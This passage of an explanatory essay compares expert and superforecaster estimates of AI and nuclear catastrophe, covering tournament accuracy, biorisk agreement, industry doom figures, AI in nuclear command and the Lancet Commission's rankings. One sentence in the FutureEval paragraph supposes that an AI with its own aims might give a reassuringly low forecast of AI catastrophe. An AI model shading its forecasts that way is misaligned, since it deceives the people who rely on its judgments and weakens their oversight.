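| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
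| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, although they too thought three of the results unlikely and the fourth less likely than not. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four had the same cause, faster progress in AI than people expected. If that makes them in effect one test, the evidence favours the experts by something like 2.5 to one.

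The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but that change happened only in AI. The nuclear specialists of 2024 also expected more change than the superforecasters, both good and bad, so expecting change may be common among people who study a subject for a living.

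Over all 38 questions, the two sides were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of the educated public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made it slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

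A simple forecast of AI catastrophe multiplies the chance that very powerful AI arrives within the forecast period by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The benchmark results are evidence about the first factor. By their own conditional forecasts, superforecasters who underestimated the pace of AI should now give a higher probability of extinction than 0.38%, perhaps several times higher. The results are almost no evidence about the second factor, because a forecaster who correctly predicts that an AI will win a gold medal in mathematics may still be wrong to predict that it will turn against people.

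The institute also checked whether accuracy on the early questions correlated with people's views of the long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. This is weak evidence in either direction, because only four of the questions were about AI's results on these tests and the forecasts of long-term risks remain unscored. The early results therefore don't prove that people with low estimates, or those with high ones, are better judges of catastrophe. More questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

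Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots finished in a statistical tie with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. The main advantage of AI systems for rare events is that they can easily forecast the hundreds of independent events needed to test a 1% estimate, which would be an enormous job for a person. Researchers could also ask the same system the same question in many wordings to see how much the answer changes. But the test still requires comparable events, and none exist for nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. An AI system with aims of its own might also have a reason to give a reassuring forecast of AI catastrophe.

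### Where the two sides agree

The gap is smaller in the institute's newer studies. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has repeatedly surveyed the same people about AI since 2025, found few differences between experts and superforecasters. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Its questions are mostly about capabilities and economic effects in the next few years, and in 2022 the worried and the unworried also agreed about the near term.

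The agreement on biological risk is more interesting because it concerns deaths. In 2025 the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose. The median specialist estimate was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The institute describes the specialists and forecasters as relatively aligned on this risk.

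The two sides have good reasons to agree about the risk of an epidemic caused with the help of AI. Past epidemics and laboratory accidents supply a base rate, the route from a pathogen to an epidemic is well understood, and the threshold is far below extinction. Their disagreement about other dangers from AI therefore more likely comes from the lack of a record than from AI as a subject. But their agreement doesn't guarantee that the estimates are accurate. Most of the specialists had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, and tests showed that a model available in 2025 had already done so. By their own answers, the specialists should have immediately raised their estimate fivefold.

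### Numbers from people in the field

Individual AI researchers and executives give much higher figures than either side of the tournament. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That is over 1% a year, about 27 times the annual rate from the tournament's AI experts, who gave 3% over 78 years, or about 0.04% a year.

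Other estimates are for different events. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Elon Musk put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. Axios also reported estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, declined to give a number but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton called all such figures wild guesses and gut feelings.

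The people who publicly estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe are not a representative sample of any group. Reporters collect numbers from whoever offers one, and people who think the risk is negligible seldom work out a percentage. People also tend to join AI safety teams because they are already worried, and the same may be true of nuclear specialists. AI executives have mixed motives, since a frightening estimate makes their product sound powerful but also invites regulation.

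The tournament tried harder to recruit people with a range of views, but its experts were still an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated extinction by AI as one of the world's most important problems, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The final medians also leave out the 51% of experts who dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Though nobody has tested the idea, readers of the institute's announcement suggested that it is odd for a professor to join a months-long argument about the end of the world, and that those who do may be unusually open to dramatic conclusions.

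Selection through effective altruism doesn't explain the whole pattern. Toby Ord, a leading figure in the movement, put the existential risk from AI over a century at 10%, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. Nuclear specialists put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's nuclear figure, even though his covers more than extinction. Their estimate would presumably have been lower if they had simply absorbed views like his. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which looks more like a general difference in temperament or in how they used the scale than a shared belief about AI.

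Not all accurate forecasters give low figures. One reader of the announcement noticed that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which both had strong results in a public forecasting contest, gave higher estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. Two or three examples prove little, and members of those communities may share the movement's concerns, but the examples are a reason not to assume that the tournament's superforecasters represent skilled forecasters in general.

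### AI inside nuclear decisions

The two dangers overlap where armed forces use AI to detect attacks, analyse intelligence or advise commanders, which could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. In the false-alarm model by Barrett and colleagues, staff take an average of 3.5 minutes to recognise a false alarm, so about 24% of false alarms remain unresolved after five minutes. Software that halved the average would lower that share to about 6%. But a system that staff trusted too much could also wrongly confirm a false alarm, and an attacker who broke into it could create one. Nobody has the data to say which effect would be larger.

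Governments can promise that a person will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In the 2024 survey, specialists thought it much more likely than superforecasters did that all eight openly nuclear-armed states would promise this by 2030, perhaps because the United States, Britain and France had already done so in 2022. In November 2024, after the survey, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision. Such promises cover only the final decision, so a president could still order a launch because software had misread a radar signal.

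The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls on states to lengthen decision time, give up plans to launch on warning and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command systems. The Elders, a group of former national leaders and diplomats, have published nearly the same passage in a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. More decision time would help guard against mistakes by both software and people, so the case for it doesn't depend on estimates of AI risk.

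A war that began with such a mistake would be a nuclear catastrophe and arguably an AI catastrophe as well. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has separate chapters on weapons of mass destruction and on AI in military decision-making. Anyone who estimated a probability for each risk and added the two would count some wars twice.

### How the Lancet Commission rated both

In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked 17 threats to human health by the healthy years of life that people could lose to each between 2025 and 2100. According to Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, the top two were nuclear conflict, including the famine that would follow it, and malicious use of AI, including the creation of biological weapons. The other 15 included obesity, air pollution and smoking.

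Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, explains that the commission set these two apart because of their "extinction potential", despite their low probability. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too improbable this century, and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because it was too early to quantify the danger. In CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, commission co-chair Christopher Murray described malicious AI as a wildcard.

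The commission had no historical record of AI catastrophes to model, so it relied on expert opinion and superforecasters. Anderson traces its figures for extinction by AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, to the 2022 tournament. The figures are now four years old. Participants stopped revising their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The tournament's question was also broader than the commission's, because it covered extinction by AI of any kind, including systems that escape human control, while the commission was assessing malicious use.

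The commission described both threats to the public as a "non-zero" risk of extinction this century. That description would also fit the risk from asteroids, and it doesn't distinguish the tournament superforecasters' 0.074% estimate for nuclear war from the experts' 3% estimate for AI, which is about forty times higher.

The choice within that range matters under the commission's threshold, which is a loss of at least a billion healthy years of life by 2100. Suppose that extinction would make eight billion people lose 40 years each, or 320 billion years in all. The expected loss from extinction by AI is then 1.3 billion years at the superforecasters' 0.4%, just above the threshold, and 9.6 billion at the experts' 3%, less than half of the 23 billion that the commission attributes to obesity. The expected loss from extinction by nuclear war is 1.8 billion years at the specialists' 0.55% but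 0.24 billion at the superforecasters' 0.074%, which is below the threshold. Nuclear war still qualifies on the superforecasters' figures if smaller wars are included, because a 4% chance of losing a tenth of humanity adds about 1.3 billion years.
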